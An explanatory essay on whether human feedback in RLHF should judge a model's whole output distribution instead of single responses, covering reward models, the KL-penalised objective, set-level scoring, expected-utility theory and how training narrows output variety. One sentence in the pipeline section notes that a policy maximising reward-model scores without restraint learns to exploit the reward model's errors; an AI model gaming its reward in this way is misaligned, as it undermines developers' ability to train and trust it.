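# Should human feedback target a model's output distribution instead of individual responses?

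## What it means to give feedback on a distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on the judgments of people, called raters, about the models' outputs. Developers use it mainly on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but also on models that make pictures. It is useful where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Raters nearly always score a single response or pick the better of two. These models, however, assign a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draw one at random each time, so two users who type the same words can get different answers. Training uses the raters' judgments of individual responses to change these probabilities.

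### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions by having it imitate good examples. They then sample pairs of responses to many prompts, ask raters which response in each pair is better, and use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores each response. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses earn higher scores. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this recipe, the second step used about 33,000 prompts and the third about 31,000.

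*compar:IA* (2026) describes a comparison website that the French government runs, where a user types any prompt, reads two anonymous responses side by side and votes for one.

To get from votes to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first. $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\Delta$ is the first response's score minus the second's, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted votes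 split evenly. If the gap is 1, the higher-scoring response is predicted to win 73% of the time, and if the gap is 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the predicted probability of the raters' actual votes.

The last step then solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

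The policy $\pi$ is the model under training, which assigns a distribution of responses to every prompt. $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ is its distribution for prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, which in the first term is taken over prompts from $D$ and responses sampled from the policy. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and it equals zero only when the two distributions agree. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Developers include the KL penalty because the reward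 model only approximates what people want, and maximizing its scores without restraint trains the policy to exploit its errors.

The first formula concerns single responses, while the second maximises over the policy $\pi$, which gives a distribution over responses for each prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) defines a language model in the same way. For one prompt, the first term of the objective is the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ over all responses, so each response contributes its probability times its score, regardless of what else the policy might have produced. The KL penalty depends on the whole distribution, but it only measures distance from the reference model, and no rater has judged the spread of that model's responses.

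### A random digit and a software engineer

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, offer two requests for which this matters.

Suppose a user asks for a random digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely. No digit is a better answer than another, so a rater has no reason to prefer 3 to 5. Yet a model that always answers 7 does not do what the user asked. A rater who sees one 7 cannot detect the fault, because a perfect random generator also produces a 7 one time in ten. Ten draws would reveal it, since that generator would produce ten sevens in a row only about once in ten billion attempts. If every digit earns the same score $c$, the uniform policy and the policy that always answers 7 both have expected reward $c$. Only the KL penalty then distinguishes them, and it favours policies closer to the reference model's distribution over digits.

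An exact tie may also be unlikely. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, recounts four studies in which psychologists asked a total of 1,770 people for the first digit that came to mind, and 28.4% said 7. If raters showed the same preference when comparing responses, 7 would earn the highest score, and the policy with the highest expected reward would always answer 7.

Real models come close to doing so. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 10 and got 7 in 97% of the calls. Ansari computed the probabilities directly instead of sampling, for 18 lines of open models. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, made the distribution less uniform in all 15 lines that allowed a comparison.

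The second request is for a picture of "a software engineer". A picture of a man or a woman would fulfil it, but a hundred pictures with no women would be a poor set, and image models come close to producing one. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated a hundred pictures of a programmer with each of four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, and a classifier labelled 97 to 100% of them male. Women hold 22% of programming jobs in the United States. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five image models for ten software engineers each. Four drew no women, and the fifth, DALL·E 3, drew six. Ten pictures is a small sample, and a model that drew women 22% of the time would still draw ten men about one time in twelve. But four such results out of five are unlikely to be due to chance.

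The request for a random digit has one correct distribution, a tenth for each digit, but the words "a software engineer" don't determine whether women should appear in half the pictures, in 22% of them or in some other share. Developers can also overshoot, as when Raza and colleagues added an instruction to diversify and two of the five models drew only women.

### Which distribution?

"Distribution" can mean several things here, and an argument about one of them often fails for another. Notation from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) helps to distinguish them. It uses $u_i(x,y)$ for the value that rater $i$ places on response $y$ to prompt $x$. The rater, the prompt and the response can each vary while the other two stay fixed.

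"Distribution" here mainly means the output distribution, which is the probabilities of a model's possible responses to a fixed prompt, such as the probabilities of the ten digits or of men and women.

When the prompt varies too, the feedback is about the model's behaviour across many prompts and users. For example, Gupta and Brown report that men made up 76.4% of 8,000 pictures of twenty occupations. Such a total can hide what happens at each prompt. Two of the models that Raza and colleagues tested, Grok-2 Image and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, drew only women as nurses and teachers and only men as chief executives, software engineers and athletes. Yet women made up 40% of the pictures across these five occupations, which looks fairly balanced.

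Variety aside, judging a model's behaviour across prompts is also difficult because some improvements matter more than others. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that has slightly better style on two others. If each prompt counts as one vote, the second model wins two to one. They prove that no training method that uses only such better-or-worse votes can always find the model its developer would prefer, because the votes don't show how much each improvement matters. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for an improvement, but raters would still be judging individual responses.

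Replacing each response with its score gives a third distribution. The ten digits differ in content but share one score, so a policy can have great diversity and no variance in quality. The reverse can also happen. For example, one model might always give a passable answer to a question about drug doses, worth 5, while another gives an excellent answer worth 10 half the time and a dangerous one worth 0 the other half. Both have an expected reward of 5, so the objective above rates them equally apart from the KL penalty, though many people would not consider them equally good.

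All three of these describe the model. The spread of opinion among raters instead describes how votes vary with $i$ when the prompt and the response are both fixed. This spread has its own literature, called distributional preference learning, a name easily confused with feedback on a model's output distribution. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) start from hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's vote but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion the rater applied. They prove that an ordinary reward model, fitted to pooled votes, ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking can disadvantage minorities. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell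 Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Advice about the grant therefore loses most of its comparisons, however much it matters to the few who need it.

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score for a response with a distribution of scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean and a variance; in another, it predicts probabilities over evenly spaced scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then had the reward models compare pairs of responses to prompts that users had written to extract harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. When the researchers instead ranked responses by the low end of each distribution, this fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary requests fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. More recently, Wang,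 He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, dropped the assumption that the scores follow a fixed shape and checked their results against repeated human ratings.

Disagreement among raters is separate from variety in a model's responses. Raters might disagree sharply about a reply even if the model gave it every time. When a model is asked for a random digit, everyone agrees that 7 is an acceptable answer, but their agreement doesn't measure how often the model gives it.

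If raters split evenly between a picture of a female engineer and a picture of a male one, they may all be indifferent and guessing, or half of them may firmly prefer each picture. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that these cases cannot be distinguished from anonymous forced choices alone. Asking the same rater twice reveals lasting disagreement, and letting raters abstain reveals indifference. But even knowing exactly why raters split would not settle what share of the pictures should show women.

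### Forms that the feedback could take

Raters could express a view of an output distribution in at least four ways.

Comparing sets of samples is the form of distributional feedback closest to present practice. A rater sees, say, ten pictures from one policy beside ten from another and chooses a set. Wang, Zhao and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula to this case by scoring the whole group, $r(\mathcal{G},x)$, instead of a single response, and they train models on such comparisons. Their experiment with random numbers, however, needed no raters. They built about 3,000 pairs of groups and marked the uniform ones as preferred, which they could do only because they knew the correct distribution.

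A rater could instead judge a summary of behaviour. *GLEaN* (2026), a study of how the public understands bias in image models, generated more than 1,000 pictures for each prompt, such as "a software engineer", and blended each set into a single face. Some participants saw these portraits, while others saw a table of the gender, skin tone, age and emotion that a classifier had found in the pictures. A summary covers far more responses than anyone could view one by one, but its designer decides in advance which features count.

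The third way is to ask people to choose between stated percentages, such as 22% or 50% of the engineers being women. This removes the chance variation of small samples. But the percentages must be true of the model, and the model's own account is a poor source for them. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. The model described this target correctly when asked, but then chose the 70% option in all 200 calls.

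Finally, people could specify a target distribution directly instead of making comparisons, and models can be trained to match it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which the prompt specifies a distribution and training adjusts the model's probabilities to match. *Sample What You Say* (2026) applies the same idea to spreads of opinion and to lists of valid answers. After this training, the median share of valid answers that a model produced at least once in 500 draws rose from 71% to 93%. With these methods, the difficulty is in choosing the target probabilities, which a person still has to do.

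Two questions follow, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether training loses anything when raters judge only single responses. The random digit example suggests that it does, but a random digit is an unusual request, and scores for single responses may capture much of what people want from a model. The second is whether people can supply what is lost, if anything is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that even ordinary comparisons assume that the rater has a preference and that the task captures it, when some votes have no preference behind them. A rater who has never considered how often a model should describe a software engineer as a woman, or how many bad answers an excellent one is worth, will still choose a set of responses or name a percentage when asked. Only evidence about people can show whether that choice expresses a stable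 view.

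## When judging single responses is enough

A 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports the view that training loses nothing when raters judge single responses. They proved that a person whose preferences meet four conditions values a risky option at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If raters meet these conditions, developers need only a score for each response to compare any two policies. But whether a rater meets them can depend on what counts as an outcome.

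### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, called axioms. The letters can stand for outcomes or lotteries.

1. Completeness: for any A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A.
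2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability q and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with probability q and C otherwise, whatever C and q are.

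A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$, called utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(o_k)$$

Here lottery $L$ gives outcome $o_k$ with probability $p_k$. The preferences determine $u$ except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale.

Choices between lotteries reveal the utilities. In the earlier question about drug doses, suppose an excellent answer has utility 10 and a dangerous one 0. If a rater considers a guaranteed passable answer as good as a 90% chance of an excellent answer and a 10% chance of a dangerous one, the passable answer has utility 9. A model that always gives the passable answer is then worth 9, while a model that gives excellent and dangerous answers equally often is worth 5. So scores for single responses can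 express a strong dislike of rare failures, provided the scores are utilities in this sense.

Ordinary votes may not supply such scores. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking the responses isn't enough. Suppose one model gives responses worth 2 and 4 equally often, and another gives responses worth 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first model is better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four responses unchanged, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second model is now better. The Bradley–Terry model estimates gaps between scores, but it infers them from how consistently raters vote, which may not match the risks they would accept. The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but developers may not have found them.

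### The argument for single-response scores

Applied to a model's answers to one prompt, the theorem gives a short argument:

1. A policy is a lottery whose outcomes are responses.
2. A coherent rater's preferences between such lotteries obey the four axioms.
3. By the theorem, the rater therefore values a policy at $V(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, u(x,y)$.
4. So scores for single responses are enough to compare any two policies.

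The formula for $V(\pi)$ has the same form as the first term of the RLHF objective, with the utility $u$ in place of the reward model's score $r$. If the argument is sound, standard RLHF already aims at the right quantity.

The first premise fits how the models work, since they draw one response at random, and how RLHF trains them. Lambert contrasts RLHF, which works on whole responses, with instruction tuning, which adjusts a model's predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) takes the same step for reinforcement learning in general. Its outcomes are trajectories, complete records of the situations an agent met and the actions it took. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its full response.

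The second premise depends mainly on independence. Suppose two policies both give response C 70% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases, the first gives A and the second gives B, and the rater prefers B to A. The policies do equally well when C comes up, and the second does better otherwise. The user never receives C together with A or B, so it's hard to see how C could change the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the independence axiom compelling in the abstract, but adds that people sometimes break it without seeming irrational, as in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between money lotteries. In such examples, the value of one outcome depends on what else might have happened.

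Independence has a strong consequence for variety. If a policy gives A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, its value is

$$p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B) = u(B) + p\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

which is a straight line in $p$. If A has the higher utility, the best policy always gives A. If B does, the best policy always gives B. If they tie, every value of $p$ is equally good. The same holds for any number of responses: no mixture is better than the best response in it. In the RLHF objective, only the KL penalty can favour a mixture. Someone who thinks that pictures of software engineers should include both women and men, and who would mind if they didn't, therefore has to reject one of the premises.

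### A preference that no single-response score expresses

Imagine a rater who looks at two pictures of a software engineer, drawn independently from the same policy. The rater gives the pair 1 point if one picture shows a woman and the other a man, and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that a picture shows a woman. The pictures can differ with the woman first or with the man first, so the expected score is

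$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 0 if the model draws only women or only men, and it peaks at 1/2 when $p = 1/2$. At $p = 0.22$, women's share of programming jobs in the United States, it is 0.34.

No score for single pictures can reproduce these values. Suppose some score $g$ did. A policy that always draws women has value 0, and so does one that always draws men, so $g(\text{woman})$ and $g(\text{man})$ must both be 0. Then every policy would have value 0, including the even mixture, which should have 1/2. A single-picture score can't rank the policies correctly either, because its expected value is linear in $p$ and so can't rise and then fall as these values do.

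Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this difference into a definition. They propose set reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on scores for sets of its outputs, and they reserve the name for scores that no single-output score can replace. Let $f$ be a score for $n$ independent responses. The objective is reducible if there is a score $g$ for single responses such that

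$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi}\big[f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[g(x,y)\big] \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

and irreducible if there is none. Showing raters a set is therefore not enough to make a difference. If they score ten responses by their average quality, the objective is reducible, and rating the ten separately would have led to the same policy.

The definition requires that $g$ stay the same for every policy. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) explains that without this condition every objective would be reducible. One could score a response by the average score of the sets that contain it, with the other members drawn from the current policy. In the example, a picture of a woman would get $1-p$, the chance that the other picture shows a man, and a picture of a man would get $p$. These scores average $2p(1-p)$, but they change with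 the policy.

At $p = 0.22$, a picture of a woman is worth 0.78 and a picture of a man 0.22. If a developer fitted a reward model to these values and never updated it, the policy with the highest expected reward would draw only women, and every pair of its pictures would score 0. Set reinforcement learning methods avoid this by rescoring sets from the current policy during training.

An irreducible objective can still favour the same policy as scoring responses individually. Suppose a set of $n$ answers to a mathematics question scores 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. If each answer is independently correct with probability $q$, the expected score is $1-(1-q)^n$. For two or more answers, this is nonlinear in $q$, so the objective is irreducible. But the score always rises with $q$, so for a single question the objective ranks policies exactly as ordinary correctness does. Orney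 and colleagues calculate that an incorrect answer never earns positive credit under this objective.

Accuracy on single responses and success over several attempts can rank models differently when there is more than one question. For example, one model might always solve the first of two questions and never the second, while another has a 50% chance of solving either question on each attempt. Both are right half the time. With two attempts per question, the first model still solves half of the questions, but the second solves three quarters on average.

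### How many responses a preference requires

The pair score led to a formula with $p^2$ in it, and larger sets lead to higher powers. The expected score of $n$ independent responses is

$$\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_n} \pi(y_1 \mid x)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid x)\; f(x,y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Each term multiplies $n$ probabilities, so the total is a polynomial of degree at most $n$ in the response probabilities. Conversely, *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) shows how to construct, for any polynomial of degree $n$ in the probabilities, a score for $n$ draws whose expected value is that polynomial. The degree of a preference is therefore the number of responses that must be scored together.

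| Property of the output distribution | Score whose average equals it | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | The quality of the response | 1 |
| Chance that two responses differ | 1 if they differ, otherwise 0 | 2 |
| Variance in quality | Half the squared difference in quality | 2 |
| Chance that $k$ responses all match | 1 if they all match, otherwise 0 | $k$, given at least three possible responses |
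| Entropy | None | No fixed number |
| Median quality | None | No fixed number |

You can check the row on variance with the model that gives drug advice worth 10 or 0 equally often. Two of its answers differ half the time, and half the squared difference is then 50, so the average is 25, which is the variance. Averaging scores of single responses cannot give this result. A policy that always gives 10 and a policy that always gives 0 both have zero variance, so an average of such scores would also give zero for an equal mixture of the two, whose variance is 25.

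Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$, is a common measure of how widely a distribution spreads. It isn't a polynomial, because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Sets can only approximate it, using the series

$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{1}{k} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(1-\pi(y \mid x)\big)^k$$

in which the term for $k$ requires $k+1$ responses: one that equals $y$ and $k$ more that don't. For a uniformly random digit, sets of two capture 39% of the entropy in this way, and sets of ten about 90%. The median fails for another reason. As the share of excellent drug answers passes one half, the median quality jumps from 0 to 10, and polynomials don't jump. The same is true of other quantiles, such as the quality that 95% of responses exceed.

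Casalaina-Martin and colleagues studied a related problem in statistics. A forecaster reports some property of a distribution, then sees one or more draws from it and receives a penalty. The penalty elicits the property if the true value is the only report that minimizes the expected penalty. For example, the squared distance between the report and one draw elicits the mean. No penalty that uses one draw elicits the variance. Such a penalty would have to make zero the best report for each of the two policies with constant answers, since each has zero variance. Zero would then also be the best report for an even mixture of them, but the mixture's variance is 25. With two draws, the squared distance between the report and half the squared difference of the draws elicits the variance.

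The contrast is larger for the chance that two draws match. With two draws, the forecaster needs to report only one number, but with one draw, the forecaster must report enough numbers to describe the whole distribution, which is nine for the ten digits. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues also construct smooth properties that no fixed number of draws can elicit as a single number.

However, eliciting a property differs from rewarding it. A suitable penalty elicits the median from one draw, even though the median is not the expected score of a set of any size. With only two outcomes, a forecaster can report $p$ after single draws and then calculate $2p(1-p)$. Similarly, a developer could look at pictures of engineers one at a time, count the women and work out how varied the policy is. Single pictures therefore contain the information about variety, but adding up a fixed score for each picture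 can never reward it.

Ordinary ratings of single responses are enough to calculate the variance in quality, as long as they are numbers on a common scale, because the variance depends only on the average rating and the average squared rating. This narrows the case for set-level judgments. Higher moments require more averages. *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* (Jia, 2026) proves that, for the $n$th central moment (the average $n$th power of the distance from the mean), penalties based on one draw require a report of exactly $n$ numbers. The proof covers reports that can be checked with a set of equations about averages. The variance needs two numbers, and the fourth central moment needs four. None of these calculations gives the rater's opinion of the result, so a developer who knows that a policy has a variance of 25 still has to find out how much average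 quality people would give up to lower it.

Pairs can also be easier to work with, even when single draws would be enough in principle. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues simulated data whose average rose and fell in waves while its variance stayed constant. They fitted one straight line to the squared differences between neighbouring points, and separate straight lines to the average and the average square. With enough data, the pairs gave much smaller errors, because straight lines could not follow the waves.

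Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by whether one could produce every ranking of policies that another could, in every environment. A function of trajectories, which corresponds to scoring single responses, can express strictly less than a function of the lottery over trajectories, which corresponds to scoring the whole output distribution. Scores for sets of $n$ responses fall between the two, since they include every single-response score but allow only polynomials in the output probabilities.

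One of their examples is the goal of making some trajectory occur at least half the time, with no further benefit above that level. A single-trajectory score that favoured this trajectory would keep rewarding increases in its frequency up to 100%. A requirement that women appear in at least 22% of the pictures has the same form.

Subramani and colleagues also prove that functions of the lottery are exactly as expressive as a method that calculates several average rewards and then combines them with any formula. The engineers would need only one average. They could give each picture of a woman 1 point and each picture of a man 0, so that the average is $p$, and then apply $2p(1-p)$ to it. The result depends on applying the formula after averaging instead of before. But in general, the method may need a separate reward for every step an agent could take. Subramani and colleagues conclude that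 no method in their comparison is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

Functions of the lottery are not at the top of the ranking. People could order lotteries by strict priority, so that no gain in a lesser goal compensates for a loss in a greater one, and some such orderings don't correspond to any numerical score. People could also distinguish policies by what those policies would do in situations they never reach.

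### What counts as an outcome

The rater who rewards differing pictures violates independence if an outcome is one picture. This rater is indifferent between a policy that draws only women and one that draws only men, since both are worth 0. Suppose each is mixed half and half with the policy that draws only men. The first becomes an even mixture of women and men, worth 1/2, while the second still draws only men and is worth 0. Independence requires the rater to remain indifferent, but the rater now prefers the first.

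If an outcome is a pair of pictures, the same rater obeys all four axioms. A pair has utility 1 if the pictures differ and 0 if they match, and the rater chooses the policy with the higher expected utility. The rater's preferences are the same as before, and only the description of the outcomes has changed.

The two descriptions disagree because there are two ways to mix policies. A developer could flip a coin once to decide whether to release a model that draws only women or one that draws only men, or could release a single model that in effect flips a coin for every picture. These are the same lottery for someone who will see only one picture, but not for someone who will see two, because the two pictures always match after the single flip and differ half the time with a flip for each picture. Independence applied to pairs concerns the single flip, and this rater obeys it, because a coin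 flip between two worthless policies is worth nothing. The model that flips for every picture is a different lottery over pairs, and the axioms allow it to be better.

The weak point in the argument for single-response scores is its first premise, that a policy is a lottery over single responses. The premise holds for a person who asks once and cares only about the answer they receive, and then a score for each response is enough. It fails for a user who asks for ten ideas to choose from, or for a developer who cares about the whole set of pictures the public sees. Both preferences are coherent. Some people might also value a mixture for its own sake, even if only one response is ever drawn, and a preference over sets of responses wouldn't explain that.

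### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of the argument could reply that an outcome should include everything that matters to the rater. A picture of a man would then be one outcome if the model draws women half the time and a different outcome if it never draws women. The rater can assign the two outcomes different utilities without violating independence, because the axiom applies only when the mixtures share the same third option, and under this description they don't.

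The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the general objection to this move. If people may always redescribe outcomes, every set of preferences counts as rational, and the theory becomes "vacuous" as a standard. For example, if the description of each response names the policy that produced it, then any valuation of policies, $V(\pi)$, satisfies the expected utility formula, because one can give every response from $\pi$ the utility $V(\pi)$.

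There are two common answers. The first is to limit which descriptions are acceptable. A description might have to explain a person's preferences simply as well as accurately, or mention only differences that someone could reasonably care about. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a framework for stating such limits, which separates an option's own properties from those that depend on its context. For example, showing a man is a property of the picture itself, while being one of many pictures of men from the same model depends on the context. The second is to accept that preferences can always be made to fit, and to use the theory to describe what people want rather than to judge whether they are rational.

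The description in terms of pairs meets the first answer's standard well, because it is simple and people can reasonably care about a difference between two pictures. It can also turn out to be wrong. Any score for pairs makes the value of a policy quadratic in $p$, so the rater's approval can change direction at most once as the share of women rises from 0 to 100%. Suppose a rater likes shares of 20% and 80% but dislikes 0%, 50% and 100%. This approval changes direction three times, so no score for pairs or triples fits it, and the outcome would have to contain at least four pictures. The description that names the policy is compatible with any pattern of approval.

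Even if we allow any redescription, we can use it only to defend the rater's coherence, not the conclusion that single-response scores are enough. The new utilities depend on both the response and facts about the rest of the distribution, so they are policy-dependent scores, which the definition of a reducible objective excludes. A rater who sees only one picture cannot tell which of these utilities to give it.

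## How training on single responses narrows what a model says

Only the KL penalty can favour a mixture of responses, so its weight, β, determines how much variety remains after RLHF. At the weights developers normally use, a slim majority of raters preferring one response can remove most of that variety.

### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Take a prompt with two possible responses. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the reference model gives the first one, $q$ the probability that the trained policy gives it, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the two scores. The RLHF objective for this prompt is

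$$q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2 - \beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{\rho} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\rho}\right]$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}$$

The gap between the scores is divided by β, so a small β magnifies it. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the first response, a reward model that fits their votes under the Bradley–Terry formula has a gap of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Substituting this in gives

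$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Each response's probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times its vote share raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on votes without a separate reward model. They report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100.

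If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the majority's favourite ends up with these probabilities:

| Raters' votes | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. The 51 to 49 vote in the first row corresponds to a score gap of 0.04, and a reward model could easily be wrong by that much about two responses that raters like equally. At β = 0.01, the best policy would turn that error into a 98% preference for one of them.

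These are the probabilities at the optimum, and training that stops early ends closer to the reference model. But the reference model is also biased. Suppose it gives the first response 20% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer that response. Even at β = 1, the best policy gives it 27% of the time. In the extreme case, if the reference model almost never gives a response, the trained model may not either, however many raters like it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They drew pairs of responses from the open model Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model often gave one of the two nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain this, because every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

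### Two remedies that keep the same votes

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, whose average is the entropy of the output distribution. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so any two responses appear in the same ratio as the votes between them, which they call preference matching. If ten digits had equal scores, each would get a tenth of the probability, whatever probabilities the reference model gave them.

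An entropy bonus also encourages nonsense, which makes up most possible strings of text. The practical version therefore applies the bonus only to responses that the reference model gives with at least a minimum probability, and keeps a KL-style penalty for the rest.

Xiao and colleagues tested preference matching by comparing how a trained model divided probability between two responses with how the reward model would have divided it. The average divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with preference matching for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. This measures agreement with the reward model, not with the raters. By the study's own measure of variety, entropy, preference matching made outputs less varied than standard RLHF at the same β in all nine settings tried on Llama-2-7B. In the setting that produced the 1.57 figure, average response length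 grew from 108 tokens to 254, and perplexity, a measure of text quality on which lower is better, worsened from 4.82 to 5.64.

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)$. The other penalises its cross-entropy with the reference model, $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high when the policy gives responses that the reference model finds improbable. Standard RLHF gives both parts the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α:

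$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

For two responses, the best policy is now proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. Suppose the reference model gives both responses equal probability, β = 0.1, and the vote splits 60 to 40. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 then lowers the probability of the majority response from 98% to 88%. At α = 1 it falls to 60%, which matches the vote.

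The usual way to get more varied text from a finished model is to raise its sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities for each token and soon produces non-words. Soft Preference Learning in effect flattens the distribution over whole responses, so the best ones remain the most likely. Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality. In all nine plots, Soft Preference Learning lost less quality for a given gain in diversity than DPO with a higher temperature did. It did better than all the sampling methods they tried in six of the nine. Quality still fell as diversity rose, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1.

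Neither remedy involves asking raters anything new. A 60 to 40 vote records which of two answers people preferred. Using that split as a target frequency assumes that the model should mirror a divided population, which the vote doesn't establish. Entropy is also a crude measure of variety, because it counts every rewording of a joke as another response.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far the narrowing has come from what training does with the votes. The votes may also favour conventional answers to begin with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this shows up in their ratings as a typicality bias. They model the reward as

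$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \tau \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

plus noise, where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\tau$ (our letter for their weight) measures the bias. A model that has only learned to predict text serves as the gauge of what is typical.

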